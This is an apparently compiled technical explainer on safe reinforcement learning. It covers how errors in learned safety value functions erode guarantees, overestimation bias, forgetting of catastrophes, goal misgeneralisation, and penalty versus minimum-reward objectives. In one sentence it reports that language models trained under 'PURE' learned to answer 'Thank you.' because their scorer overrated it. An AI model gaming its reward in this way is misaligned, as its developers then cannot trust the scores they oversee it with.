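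**Disturbances outside the assumed set.** Suppose an engineer assumes that the road can reduce a car's braking from 8 to no less than 6. If the car is 40 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, it can then stop about 7 metres short of the wall. If ice reduces the braking to 4, the car needs 50 metres to stop and crashes, even though the value function was exact for the assumed set. A larger set of disturbances would cover the ice, but the safe set could then shrink and could not grow. Hsu and colleagues mention a model in which the disturbance can choose any next state, which covers every possible disturbance but leaves no state safe if failure is possible.

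The proof in discrete time covers only the moments when the agent acts, so failures can still occur between them. At 20 metres per second, a car that acts every half second travels 10 metres between checks, far enough to pass through a thin barrier that neither check detects. Hsu et al. and Wang et al. both caution that designers have to rule out such failures separately.

**Starting states where failure is unavoidable.** *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) discusses states from which every trajectory ends in failure. The earlier car is in such a state when it is 30 metres from the wall and travelling at 25 metres per second. A filter switched on at that moment can only slow the car, which will still hit the wall at about 12 metres per second. If the filter had been on at 40 metres, when the value was still about 1, it could have stopped the car in time.

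## What is left of the guarantee when the value function is wrong on unseen states?

Even a small error in the value function can eliminate the guarantee, because an agent that maximises the minimum reward can lose a little margin at every step and never recover it. A learned value function always contains some error, especially in states that the training data didn't cover.

To see how much damage an error can do, suppose the learned value $\hat V(s)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value $V^*(s)$ in every state, and the agent always takes the action that looks best according to $\hat V$.

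### The classical bound for a discounted sum

An agent that maximises the discounted return compares actions by $r + \gamma \hat V(s')$, so its score for each action is wrong by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. The worst mistake happens when it underrates the best action by $\gamma\varepsilon$ and overrates another by the same amount. It then loses $2\gamma\varepsilon$ in one step. If it makes such a mistake at every step, discounting shrinks the later losses, and the total is at most

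$$2\gamma\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 0.9, however long the trajectory lasts. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2025; written around 2000) traces the result to work from the 1990s and notes that the agent's loss reaches this limit on some problems.

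They don't think the bound helps much in practice. Most training methods reduce the average squared error rather than the largest error, and on hard problems even the smallest achievable $\varepsilon$ may be too large for the bound to be informative. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is at most 10. With an error of 0.5, which is 5% of that maximum, the agent could lose 9 of the 10 points.

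### The bound for the minimum

Without a discount, an agent that maximises the minimum moves to the next state with the highest $\hat V$. By the same argument, the true value of that state is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the true value of the best next state, which is at least $V^*(s_t)$. Therefore

$$V^*(s_{t+1}) \ge V^*(s_t) - 2\varepsilon \qquad\text{and, after } k \text{ steps,}\qquad r(s_k) \ge V^*(s_0) - 2k\varepsilon.$$

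Later losses can be as large as earlier ones. An agent that starts with a margin of 1 and has errors of up to 0.05 can lose 0.1 per step, so after ten steps it has no guaranteed margin left. Reducing the errors to 0.001 extends the guarantee to 500 steps, or 50 seconds for a car that makes ten decisions a second.

The losses can add up. Suppose a plane flies over a line of airfields, each with a shorter runway than the last. Landing at airfield $k$ leaves $1 - 0.1k$ kilometres of runway to spare, and the margin keeps that value afterwards. The margin in the air is always 1. At airfield 11 the plane runs out of fuel and has to land on a runway that is 100 metres too short.

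| Plane is above | Landing, true value | Landing, learned value | Flying on, true value | Flying on, learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfield 0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Airfield 5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Airfield 9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.05 |
| Airfield 10 | 0.0 | −0.05 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

No learned value is wrong by more than 0.05, yet flying on always looks as good as landing. If ties go to flying on, the plane passes eleven usable runways and overruns the twelfth. (Making each runway 99 metres shorter than the last, instead of 100, would break the ties in the same direction.)

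A safety filter with a cautious threshold wouldn't save the plane. It would hand control to the fallback policy earlier, but that policy uses the same learned values, so it would fly on too.

The loss of $2\varepsilon$ per step is a worst case, and many errors do no harm. Baxter and Bartlett point out that an agent's choices depend only on how it ranks the next states. If every value is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still correct. The agent also chooses correctly whenever the best next state is more than $2\varepsilon$ better than the others. For example, a driver choosing between braking (value 5) and coasting (value −5) will choose correctly if $\varepsilon$ is less than 5.

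The plane's value function violates the value inequality from the previous section, because its learned value falls by 0.1 from one airfield to the next even if the agent takes the action that looks best. A function that satisfies the inequality loses nothing per step, even if it is far too low everywhere, and one that violates it by at most $\delta$ loses at most $\delta$ per step. So for safety, a crude function that satisfies the inequality is better than an accurate one that doesn't.

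Training with the discounted safety equation restores the $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ bound, but only for the discounted score, which already counts distant violations as safe. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) states the theory without a discount and then trains a discounted version, as is typical.

### Values that are too low and values that are too high

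If a warehouse robot wrongly gives a doorway a value of −0.2, a safety filter will keep it out of every room behind the doorway, however safe those rooms are. Taking the minimum passes the full error back to every state from which the robot must go through the doorway, whereas in a discounted sum with $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 would count for only about 0.35 ten steps earlier.

If the robot instead gives a stairwell a value of 0.3 when the true value is −1, the filter will let it drive to the edge. The robot then breaks, rather than losing work as in the first case.

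Experience corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. A robot that avoids the doorway because its estimated value is too low gets no new data about it, so the error may be permanent. If the stairwell's estimated value is too high, the robot goes there and soon collects data that corrects the error. This is useful in a simulator, but a physical robot has to fall down the stairs to get that data.

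Researchers call an unsafe state that a network classifies as safe "false-safe". *ConDR* (2026) counts it as a false negative because the network failed to detect danger, while *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) counts it as a false positive because the network wrongly predicted safety. The false-negative rate in the first paper therefore corresponds to the false-positive rate in the second.

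### Why choosing the best-looking action favours overestimates

Even if a network makes both errors equally often, an agent that picks the action with the highest value will run into overestimates more often. Suppose it has five actions, all with a true value of −0.1, and the network's errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.2 and 0.2. An action looks safe if its error is at least 0.1, which happens a quarter of the time. The chance that at least one of the five looks safe is

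$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76.$$

The highest of the five learned values averages 0.03, although every true value is −0.1. If the true values were all 0.1, at least one action would look safe 99.9% of the time. Picking the maximum almost eliminates the harmless mistake of rejecting every safe action, but it makes the dangerous mistake of accepting an unsafe action three times as likely as with a single action. With ten actions instead of five, the probability of the dangerous mistake rises from 76% to 94%.

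The chance is higher when the errors are independent. A neural network often makes similar errors on similar actions, and if all five errors were the same, the chance would stay at 25%.

*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) explains that the same bias affects ordinary Q-learning. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described it in 1993 and proved that Q-learning can fail to find the best policy if the overestimates are large relative to $1-\gamma$. In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed using two estimates, one to choose the action and the other to evaluate it. In the five-action example, a second network with independent errors would rate the chosen action as safe 25% of the time instead of 76%. The language models that learned to reply "Thank you." under PURE had also found a reply that their scorer rated too highly.

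When the objective is a minimum rather than a sum, the true value of a state can't exceed the present reward. A programmer can therefore limit overestimates by replacing $\hat V(s)$ with $\min(\hat V(s), r(s))$ wherever the reward is known. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) builds this limit into its network's output.

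The cap limits overestimates in states where something is already wrong, but not those that come from a hazard further ahead. The car that is 30 metres from the wall at 25 metres per second has a true value of about −9, but the cap would allow any learned value up to 30. It wouldn't help the plane either, since the margin in the air is always 1.

### What an agent gives up without a discount

Discounting can also protect an agent from errors in what it has learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) reports that Nan Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that planning with a lower discount factor may prevent overfitting to an estimated model of the environment. An agent overfits when its plan exploits patterns that appear in the data by chance and don't hold in reality.

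With $\gamma = 0$, an agent that knows its immediate rewards chooses the action with the highest one, so mistakes about the future can't affect its choice. With a higher $\gamma$, its choice depends on longer chains of predictions. If each prediction independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a chain of 10 has about a 90% chance of being entirely correct, while a chain of 100 has about a 37% chance.

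The protection can reduce reward, according to a bound that Lipton and colleagues prove for their own method. If the true discount factor is 0.99, planning with 0.98 halves the effect of estimation errors, but ignoring more of the future can lower the average reward by up to half of its highest possible value.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that uses the discounted safety equation hardly reacts to a predicted violation 100 steps away. This is helpful if the model's prediction is wrong, but disastrous if it is right. An undiscounted agent reacts fully in both cases, so its long-range predictions have to be accurate.

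### Agents that forget a catastrophe

A state can become unfamiliar again after an agent has visited it. Deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network for Q-learning, train on a store of recent experience. Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, new experience gradually pushes examples of it out of the store. The network then stops giving the catastrophe a low value, and the agent returns to it.

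Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with a game simple enough to solve by hand. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 each turn, plus some random noise. The reward is the player's height, which rises to the right, but going over either edge ends the game. The best policy is to go right below some threshold and left above it. The DQN quickly learned a good policy, but as training continued it began always moving right and kept falling off. On the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart, the DQN also settled into a constant rate of failures.

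One remedy is a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and the dangerous ones are stored separately so that they remain in its training data. Its prediction then lowers the value of risky states. In a game where the agent can fall off a hill, every agent with this second network stopped falling within 14 runs. Training the original network on more examples of catastrophes didn't help.

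The second network has to detect danger early enough for the agent to avoid it. In the pole task, Lipton and colleagues first used a short warning period, and some agents kept failing because the network detected danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover. A period of 20 steps worked better. Agents with the second network scored higher on three Atari games, but in one of them, Seaquest, they lost lives about as often as agents without it.

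All of these agents maximised a sum of rewards, so the experiments don't directly test agents that maximise the minimum reward. A network that learns minimum values from recent experience would probably forget in the same way, because the forgetting comes from the data, not the objective.

### New environments after training on a few

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents avoid a familiar danger in a new place. Each environment was a 5-by-5 grid with one goal, worth 1, and one lava square, worth −1. The agents trained on a limited number of layouts and then attempted each unseen test layout once. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, and entering the lava as a catastrophe.

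A standard DQN trained on 1,000 layouts still entered the lava on some test layouts. Agents could fail this way even after performing perfectly on every training layout. Averaging the values of nine separately trained networks made catastrophes much rarer, and so did adding a classifier that blocks actions it labels catastrophic. The classifier seems to have blocked too many actions, because with more than 100 training layouts, agents that used it solved fewer test layouts than the standard DQN did.

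The improvement did not carry over to CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, and combining the five did not significantly reduce catastrophes. They suspect this is because the player in the grid enters the lava one step after the wrong choice, whereas the player in CoinRun jumps and lands in it several steps later, unable to change course in mid-air.

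A safety value function is meant for this problem, since its value should turn negative at the moment of the jump. But it would have to learn from the same few levels which jumps are fatal, and this experiment did not include one.

Disagreement among the five agents helped predict a catastrophe, so it could be a signal to call a human. It helped most when the agents had trained on only 10 levels and the warning came one step ahead. It helped less with more training levels, and less when the warning came ten steps ahead, which would have given a human time to act.

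### How often do learned safety values miss danger?

The clearest figure is the one for ReGuard, which rated as safe 44% of the actions from which it then failed to recover.

Researchers can also start many runs from states that a network classifies as safe and count the failures, as *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* does. The paper warns that this measures whether the learned value and the learned policy agree. A run may fail because of the policy rather than an error in the value, but this distinction hardly matters to someone who has to rely on that policy.

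On small problems, a grid solution can show where a learned value function is wrong. Wang and colleagues used one for a car with five state variables on a race track in an area of 6 by 4 metres. The car had to stay on the track and keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second. The learned safety functions were conservative, in that their errors were mostly safe states rejected as unsafe. This is reassuring only for problems small enough to solve without a network.

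Jang and Xiao expect more trouble when one network has to handle many arrangements of obstacles. The network can then overestimate or underestimate the value of a state, and in arrangements that are rare in the training data, it can judge unsafe states to be safe without warning.

An overall error rate also doesn't show where the errors are. If a network misjudges 1% of all states, and all of these errors fall in the 5% of states near obstacles, then it misjudges one in five states in that region, where a robot working between obstacles spends most of its time.

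### What the remedies certify

The main remedies differ in what they guarantee and for which states.

| Remedy | What it certifies | For which states |
|---|---|---|
| Train several networks and trust the lowest value | Nothing by itself | None |
| Use a limit on how fast the value can change | A lower limit on the value | States close enough to a tested state |
| Check the value inequality on samples | A limit on how often it fails | States drawn in the same way as the samples |
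| Run the safety policy from sampled states | A limit on how often it fails | Starting states drawn in the same way as the samples |
| Simulate a backup policy before every action | Safety from the present state onwards | Every accepted state, if the model is exact |

Suppose the five-action example uses several networks, and an action counts as safe only if every network gives it a value of at least zero. If the networks' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five actions looks safe is as follows.

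| Networks | True values all −0.1 | True values all 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 28% | 98% |
| 3 | 8% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 74% |

Three networks remove most of the danger with little downside, but with five, the agent rejects every safe action a quarter of the time. However, networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes on states the data didn't cover. If their errors were identical, the first column would stay at 76% no matter how many networks the designer added.

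*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of pessimism to new environments. Its system, CARL, trains several models of the environment on many variants of a task. In a new variant, it rates each plan by the average of the worst half of the predicted outcomes, or subtracts a penalty for the predicted chance of a catastrophe. The tests used a wider car, a longer pole, a robot with a different disabled joint and a robot hand with larger balls. CARL earned higher rewards with fewer catastrophic failures than the other methods. This is good evidence that disagreement between models can signal unfamiliar conditions, though the designers knew in advance which property would change and varied it in training.

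A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the true value can change with distance between states. If the value changes by at most 1 per metre, and a test has shown that one state has a value of 0.3, every state within 30 centimetres is safe. The bound therefore extends the results of a finite number of tests to every untested state nearby.

Around 2010, Raphael Fonteneau and colleagues based a planning method called min-max generalisation on this idea. They assumed a deterministic environment in which rewards and next states can't change faster than a known rate. Many such environments are consistent with a given set of recorded transitions, and the method looks for the action sequence whose lowest return across them is highest. Their worst case is therefore over what the agent doesn't know about the environment, rather than over random outcomes as in Heger's work.

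The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable ranges over 1 unit and each test covers 0.1 units on either side, two variables need 25 tests, ten need about 10 million, and 18 need about 4 trillion. Long horizons also weaken the bound on the value. If each step can increase the difference between two trajectories by 10%, a small difference can grow 117-fold in 50 steps, and the bound loosens correspondingly. Discounting by a factor of 0.9 per step would cancel this growth, which is another disadvantage of using an undiscounted agent.

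Like *ConDR*, Jang and Xiao try to keep the remaining error on the cautious side. Both work with the residual, the amount by which a learned function fails to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. *ConDR* explains that a residual of one sign raises the learned value above the true one and creates false-safe states, while the opposite sign only makes the learned unsafe set too large.

Jang and Xiao train their network to label as many states safe as possible without violating the inequality. A search procedure looks for obstacle arrangements that cause violations, and they use these counterexamples for further training. Jang and Xiao report markedly fewer collisions than with other methods on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables.

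A finite search can miss violations. Finding none in 3,000 random states shows only that the violation rate is at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.1%, 63% of 1,000-step trajectories would meet at least one violation if the visited states were like random draws. The real share could be higher, because the agent seeks out high learned values, and those are more likely to be errors. However, a single small violation needn't cause a failure, since it uses up only part of the margin.

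Another approach tests the whole policy statistically, on complete runs instead of single steps. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on a sample to limit future errors. The designer chooses a tolerable failure rate and a confidence level, and the method computes a threshold for the learned value. With the chosen confidence, the fraction of states above this threshold that are unsafe is no higher than the tolerable failure rate.

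In the simplest version, the designer fixes the threshold first, draws random states above it and runs the safety policy from each. If the policy failed from more than 1% of these states, the chance of seeing no failure in 2,292 runs would be less than one in 10 billion. So 2,292 successful runs meet the gradient-free paper's standard, a failure rate of at most 1% with a confidence of $1 - 10^{-10}$. In one of that paper's experiments, the certified set covered all the states evaluated.

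The very high confidence is about whether the sampled states were representative, not about what share of states are safe. One state in 100 may still be unsafe, and reducing that to one in a million would take about 23 million successful runs.

The certificate also assumes that the states met in use come from the same distribution as the test states. A task policy that pushes towards the edge of the safe set breaks this assumption. If it is ten times as likely as a random draw to reach the unsafe 1%, the failure rate rises to 10%, even though the certificate is still correct for states drawn from the test distribution.

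The method of Yun and colleagues avoids the problem by relying on a simulation of the backup policy instead of a learned value. This rules out some safe states, but the loss can be small. On one cross-section at a fixed speed, the learned backup policy for a vehicle with three state variables could recover from 98% of the largest possible safe set. For the quadrotor, a hand-designed backup policy could recover from 60% of the relevant states, and a learned one from 84%.

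When Yun and colleagues removed the check from the trained quadrotor, no run stayed safe. The check takes less than a millisecond per decision. But the method now needs the model of the robot's motion to be right, instead of the value function.

### The worst case over environments

A network can also learn to pursue the wrong goal because the training environments never distinguished it from the right one. Suppose an agent is trained to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is almost always in the top left corner. An agent that learns to go to the corner will do well in training but fail when the cheese is elsewhere. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent still acts competently in the new maze but pursues the wrong goal.

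In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that takes the worst case over environments instead of over time steps or random outcomes. A policy's regret in a maze is the highest return any policy could achieve there minus the return this policy achieves. The agent trains to minimise its highest regret, while an adversary looks for mazes where that regret is high. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary will keep choosing such mazes until the agent learns to look for the cheese.

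Ordinary training can provably produce an agent that goes to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only 1% of the training mazes have the cheese elsewhere, always going to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce that policy. But if the agent's highest regret on any maze is at most 0.01, its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible for any mixture of the mazes.

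Regret measures a policy's return against the best possible return, which matters when some mazes cannot be solved. If walls block every path to the cheese, every policy gets 0. An agent that maximised its lowest return over all mazes would then score 0 whatever it did, and would have no reason to look for cheese in any of them. The regret in the blocked maze is also 0, so the adversary will choose a different one. A plain minimum over environments can fail for the same reason as a minimum over time, because one unavoidable bad case gives every policy the same score.

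The experiments used three maze tasks and varied the share of training mazes that distinguish the two goals. With randomly chosen mazes, agents pursued the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in two of the tasks and 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every version of the regret method worked at 1%. The strongest version, which could edit mazes and had access to the best possible return in each, worked in all three tasks even when the share was one in 100,000.

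That version had information that a real designer usually lacks. When the same adversary had to estimate the best possible return from past attempts, it did worse than random mazes in the most complicated task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the informative mazes are available in training and have correct rewards. The method can't work if no such maze comes up and the adversary can't create one.

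## What does the minimum objective cost, and would a large penalty do instead?

An agent that maximises its minimum reward turns down any gain, however large, if getting it lowers that minimum even slightly. Suppose it can choose either a reward of 1 at every step forever, or 0.99 at the first step and 100 at every later step. The minimum rewards are 1 and 0.99, so it chooses the constant 1, giving up 99 points at every later step to avoid losing 0.01 at the first.

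The designer can soften this by capping rewards at a level that is good enough. With a cap of 0.5, both options score 0.5, but the agent still has no reason to choose the one that gives a reward of 100.

### Ties, indifference and doing nothing

A single unavoidable low reward also makes an agent indifferent between plans that avoid anything worse. If a courier robot has to start by crossing a wet yard, with a reward of −2, every plan with no lower reward has a minimum of −2, so delivering the parcel scores the same as driving in circles.

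The indifference lasts longer if the agent tracks its running minimum. Once it has crossed the yard, an agent that uses only the value of its present state looks for the highest minimum over the rest of the trip, whereas one that tracks the running minimum still ignores everything above −2. Suppose a household robot of the second kind breaks a glass and receives −10. It then has no reason to avoid breaking nine more, and if −10 is the lowest reward the environment can give, it has no reason to prefer any later action to another. Tracking the running minimum makes the expected minimum correct in a random environment, but it also removes the agent's reason to limit the damage after an accident.

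Doing nothing is often optimal under the minimum objective. If the reward is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, a robot that stays still, 2 metres from the nearest obstacle, scores 2, while one that leaves through a doorway with 0.4 metres of clearance scores 0.4.

The usual way to make an agent reach a goal quickly is to give it a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives, but this also fails under the minimum objective. Arriving in 10 steps gives a higher total reward than arriving in 20, but the minimum reward is −1 in both cases, and it is still −1 if the agent never arrives.

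### Keeping the sum and adding a penalty

The main objection to maximising the minimum reward is that it is unnecessary, because the agent can maximise an ordinary sum of rewards with a large penalty $p$ for failure. Finishing the task still earns the agent reward, but it will give up almost any other reward to avoid failure.

Massiani and colleagues prove that a large penalty works if the environment is deterministic, the rewards are bounded, and every state from which failure is unavoidable leads to failure within some fixed number of steps, $T$. Under these conditions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe from every state where safety is possible and earns the best return of any safe policy. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory.

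If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their formula gives the following penalty, which is always large enough:

$$p = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left(\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the most an agent could gain by leaving the safe set. Dividing by $\gamma^T$ compensates for discounting, which shrinks the penalty because it may arrive up to $T$ steps after the agent enters a doomed state.

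| Steps until failure, $T$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 13 |
| 50 | 2,147 | 68 |
| 100 | about 418,000 | 177 |

A higher discount factor usually lowers the penalty needed, but not always. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, 5 seconds away. If it drives off the near edge, it falls for 1 second, gains 1 point on the way down, and breaks. Rewards $t$ seconds away are multiplied by $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the horizon. According to their formula, the penalty for breaking must exceed 59 at a horizon of 0.2 seconds, 4.4 at 1 second and 5.9 at 100 seconds to keep the robot from driving off the near edge. The penalty has to be larger at 100 seconds than at 1 second because the robot gives more weight to the 5 points it would lose by driving to safety.

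The penalty needed also depends on the task rewards. In another simulation, with $\gamma = 0.6$, Massiani and colleagues modelled a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at its target position, any positive penalty was enough. When they gave it 1 point whenever it was near the target, at any speed, it could collect points while flying past too fast to stop, and the penalty had to be 111. When the reward instead discouraged speed and thrust, the penalty had to be 136.

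When failure is binary, maximising a sum and maximising a minimum can be equivalent. If the only reward is −1 for failure, the discounted sum is $-\gamma^k$ at $k$ steps before an unavoidable failure and 0 in safe states. The discounted minimum that preserves the sign has the same values. The minimum has an advantage over the sum only when the safety margin is graded, so that the agent can tell how close it came to failure.

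### Caution without a special objective

*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) shows that an agent that maximises an ordinary discounted sum of rewards can be very careful near a catastrophe. In one example, the agent has a stock of resources and ends in a catastrophe worth −100 if the stock reaches 0. A safe action adds 1 to the stock. A risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise removes 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The reward is the change in the stock, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95.

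The agent takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe and the risky action elsewhere. A loss of 30 can lead to the catastrophe only from those states, so the agent never fails, and it still collects the higher average gain in all the others. An agent that maximised the lowest change in its stock would always take the safe action.

The behaviour reverses when both actions lose resources on average. In another example, the safe action removes 16, while the risky one adds 30 with 40% probability and otherwise removes 50. The agent gambles in the 16 states nearest the catastrophe, even though the catastrophe is now worth −100,000. From those states the safe action leads directly to the catastrophe, while winning the gamble postpones it. The agent chose the risky action in the states nearest the catastrophe in all 69 settings with declining resources that Chen tested. An agent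 that maximised the undiscounted expected minimum would be indifferent between policies, because they all reach the catastrophe eventually.

The gamble is sensible if only the agent's survival is at stake, but a penalty for the agent's failure doesn't cover harm to others. Chen's model has only one dimension and two actions, so it shows that maximising a sum of rewards can produce caution, but doesn't show that it will in a complicated environment.

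### Learning how large the penalty should be

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, extend the penalty approach to random environments and let the agent estimate the penalty itself. They don't discount, and every episode ends in a goal or in an unsafe state. A safe policy here is one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. They set the reward for unsafe states to

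$$\min\Big(R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big)$$

and prove that any lower reward makes the optimal policy safe. $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end one. The controllability $C$ is the smallest difference that switching policies makes to the probability of ending safely.

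In the simplest example, an unsafe state is one step away, a goal is two steps away, and each step gives a reward of −1. Without an extra penalty, the agent enters the unsafe state because that ends the episode sooner. The formula gives a threshold of $-1 \times 2/1 = -2$, so the agent goes to the goal if the reward for the unsafe state is below −2.

Randomness can make the required penalty far larger. If an episode can last 100 steps and the safer policy lowers the chance of failure by only one percentage point, the same rewards require a penalty of 10,000. The agent may have to give up as much as 100 points for that reduction, and it will do so only if 1% of the penalty is more than 100.

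The formula gives a penalty that is large enough, but often not the smallest that works. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that every smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, which can't be true in general. If the goal were one step away and the unsafe state two steps away, the agent would go to the goal even with no extra penalty. Their definition of $C$ also gives 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, so it makes sense only for policies that differ in safety.

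In practice the program records the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far. It uses the difference between them as the penalty whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, rather than computing $D$ or $C$.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested this on a grid with lava, where the agent sometimes slipped in a random direction. With fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. They then tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, with ten runs per method. The learned penalty gave a much lower failure rate than two methods that limit the total cost and one with neither a limit nor a learned penalty. Its returns were also lower, partly because the task gave points for moving towards the goal as well as for reaching it. They did not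 compare it with an agent that maximises a minimum, and the method handles only failures that end the episode.

### Why the minimum may still be worth having

To choose a safe penalty in advance, a designer must know how long a doomed agent can delay its failure, how much reward it can collect before then, and how strongly its actions affect the outcome. Using the sign of a safety value function avoids having to weigh failure against reward. But the discounted safety equation also depends on the horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it classifies a state as safe if a violation as large as the current margin is 100 steps away, whereas a penalty of 177 would keep an exact additive agent out of that state.

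Large penalties also make learning harder. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $T = 100$, the penalty is about 418,000, while the value of the whole task is at most 10. A 1% error in the network's estimate of the penalty would be 418 times that maximum. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and they leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety once a network approximates the values. They suggest penalising the earliest sign of failure, which would mean penalising the robot when it leaves the shelf instead of when it hits the floor.

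Despite these difficulties, penalties can work well. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalties outperformed a specialised method for constrained problems and produced policies that met the safety limits.

### Combining safety with a task

A designer can also keep the minimum objective for safety and use a different objective for the task. The main ways of doing this have different drawbacks.

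| Method | What the agent pursues | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Return, with unsafe actions overridden | Smooth behaviour, and a correct safety value function has to exist first |
| Limit on expected cost | Return, with average cost below a limit | Assurance about any single run |
| Safety first, return as tie-breaker | The highest minimum, then return | Any gain that lowers the minimum slightly |
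| Reach-avoid | Reaching a target without failing on the way | Other aspects of the task, and safety after arrival |

One drawback of safety filters is abrupt switching. Rao and colleagues add that filters can also hurt training when they replace different proposed actions with the same one, because the agent then can't tell those actions apart by their results.

**Limits on expected cost.** In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its expected return $J_r$ while keeping its expected cost $J_c$ at or below a limit $d$. Programs usually look for a solution of

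$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty that the program raises when the cost is over the limit and lowers when it is under. When the limit $d$ is 0, the cost can never be under it, so the penalty normally only grows.

If the limit on failure is above zero, the best policy may have to act at random. Massiani and colleagues show this with an example in which the agent makes a single choice. A risky action earns a point and then leads to failure, and the limit allows the agent to take it one time in ten. The best policy always takes the risky action if the penalty for failure is below 10, and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency is equally good, so no fixed penalty makes the frequency the designer wants the only best one.

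An agent can use return as a tie-breaker by finding the policies with the highest minimum, then picking the one with the highest return. This gets the courier to deliver its parcel, but an agent offered either a reward of 1 at every step or 0.99 once and 100 at every step after that would still choose the first. Exact ties also almost never occur between learned values, so noise would determine most choices.

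The designer can avoid both problems by treating all policies whose minimum stays above an acceptable level as equally safe. The agent then looks for the safe policy with the best return, which is the problem that Massiani and colleagues' penalty solves. They note that removing every action that leaves the safe set turns this into an ordinary decision process. To remove those actions, the designer must first know the safe set.

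### Reaching a target without failing on the way

Reach-avoid objectives add a target to the safety margin. Let $g(s)$ be the safety margin, and let $\ell(s)$ be positive inside the target and negative outside. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, use the opposite signs, but if positive values mean success, their equation is

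$$V(s) = \min\Big(g(s),\ \max\big(\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big)\Big).$$

The inner maximum takes the best target margin the agent reaches, now or later, and the outer minimum lowers the result if the agent gets too close to failure before then. A positive value means the agent can reach the target without failing first. Staying put outside the target now has a negative value.

This equation is not a contraction either, so Hsu and colleagues mix in some of the present score:

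$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\min\big(\ell(s), g(s)\big) + \gamma \min\Big(g(s),\ \max\big(\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big)\Big)$$

Unlike in the discounted safety equation, the error here makes the agent too cautious. Outside the target, $\ell$ is negative, so the added term can only lower the value. Suppose $\ell$ is −1 outside the target and 1 inside, and the safety margin is always 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value $k$ steps from the target is $2 \times 0.9^k - 1$, which is positive up to 6 steps away and negative from 7. The agent wrongly treats distant targets as unreachable, but it never treats an unreachable target as reachable. In a test with a point that drifts past obstacles towards a box, the computed sets of starting states that lead to success stayed inside the exact set and approached it as $\gamma$ rose towards 1.

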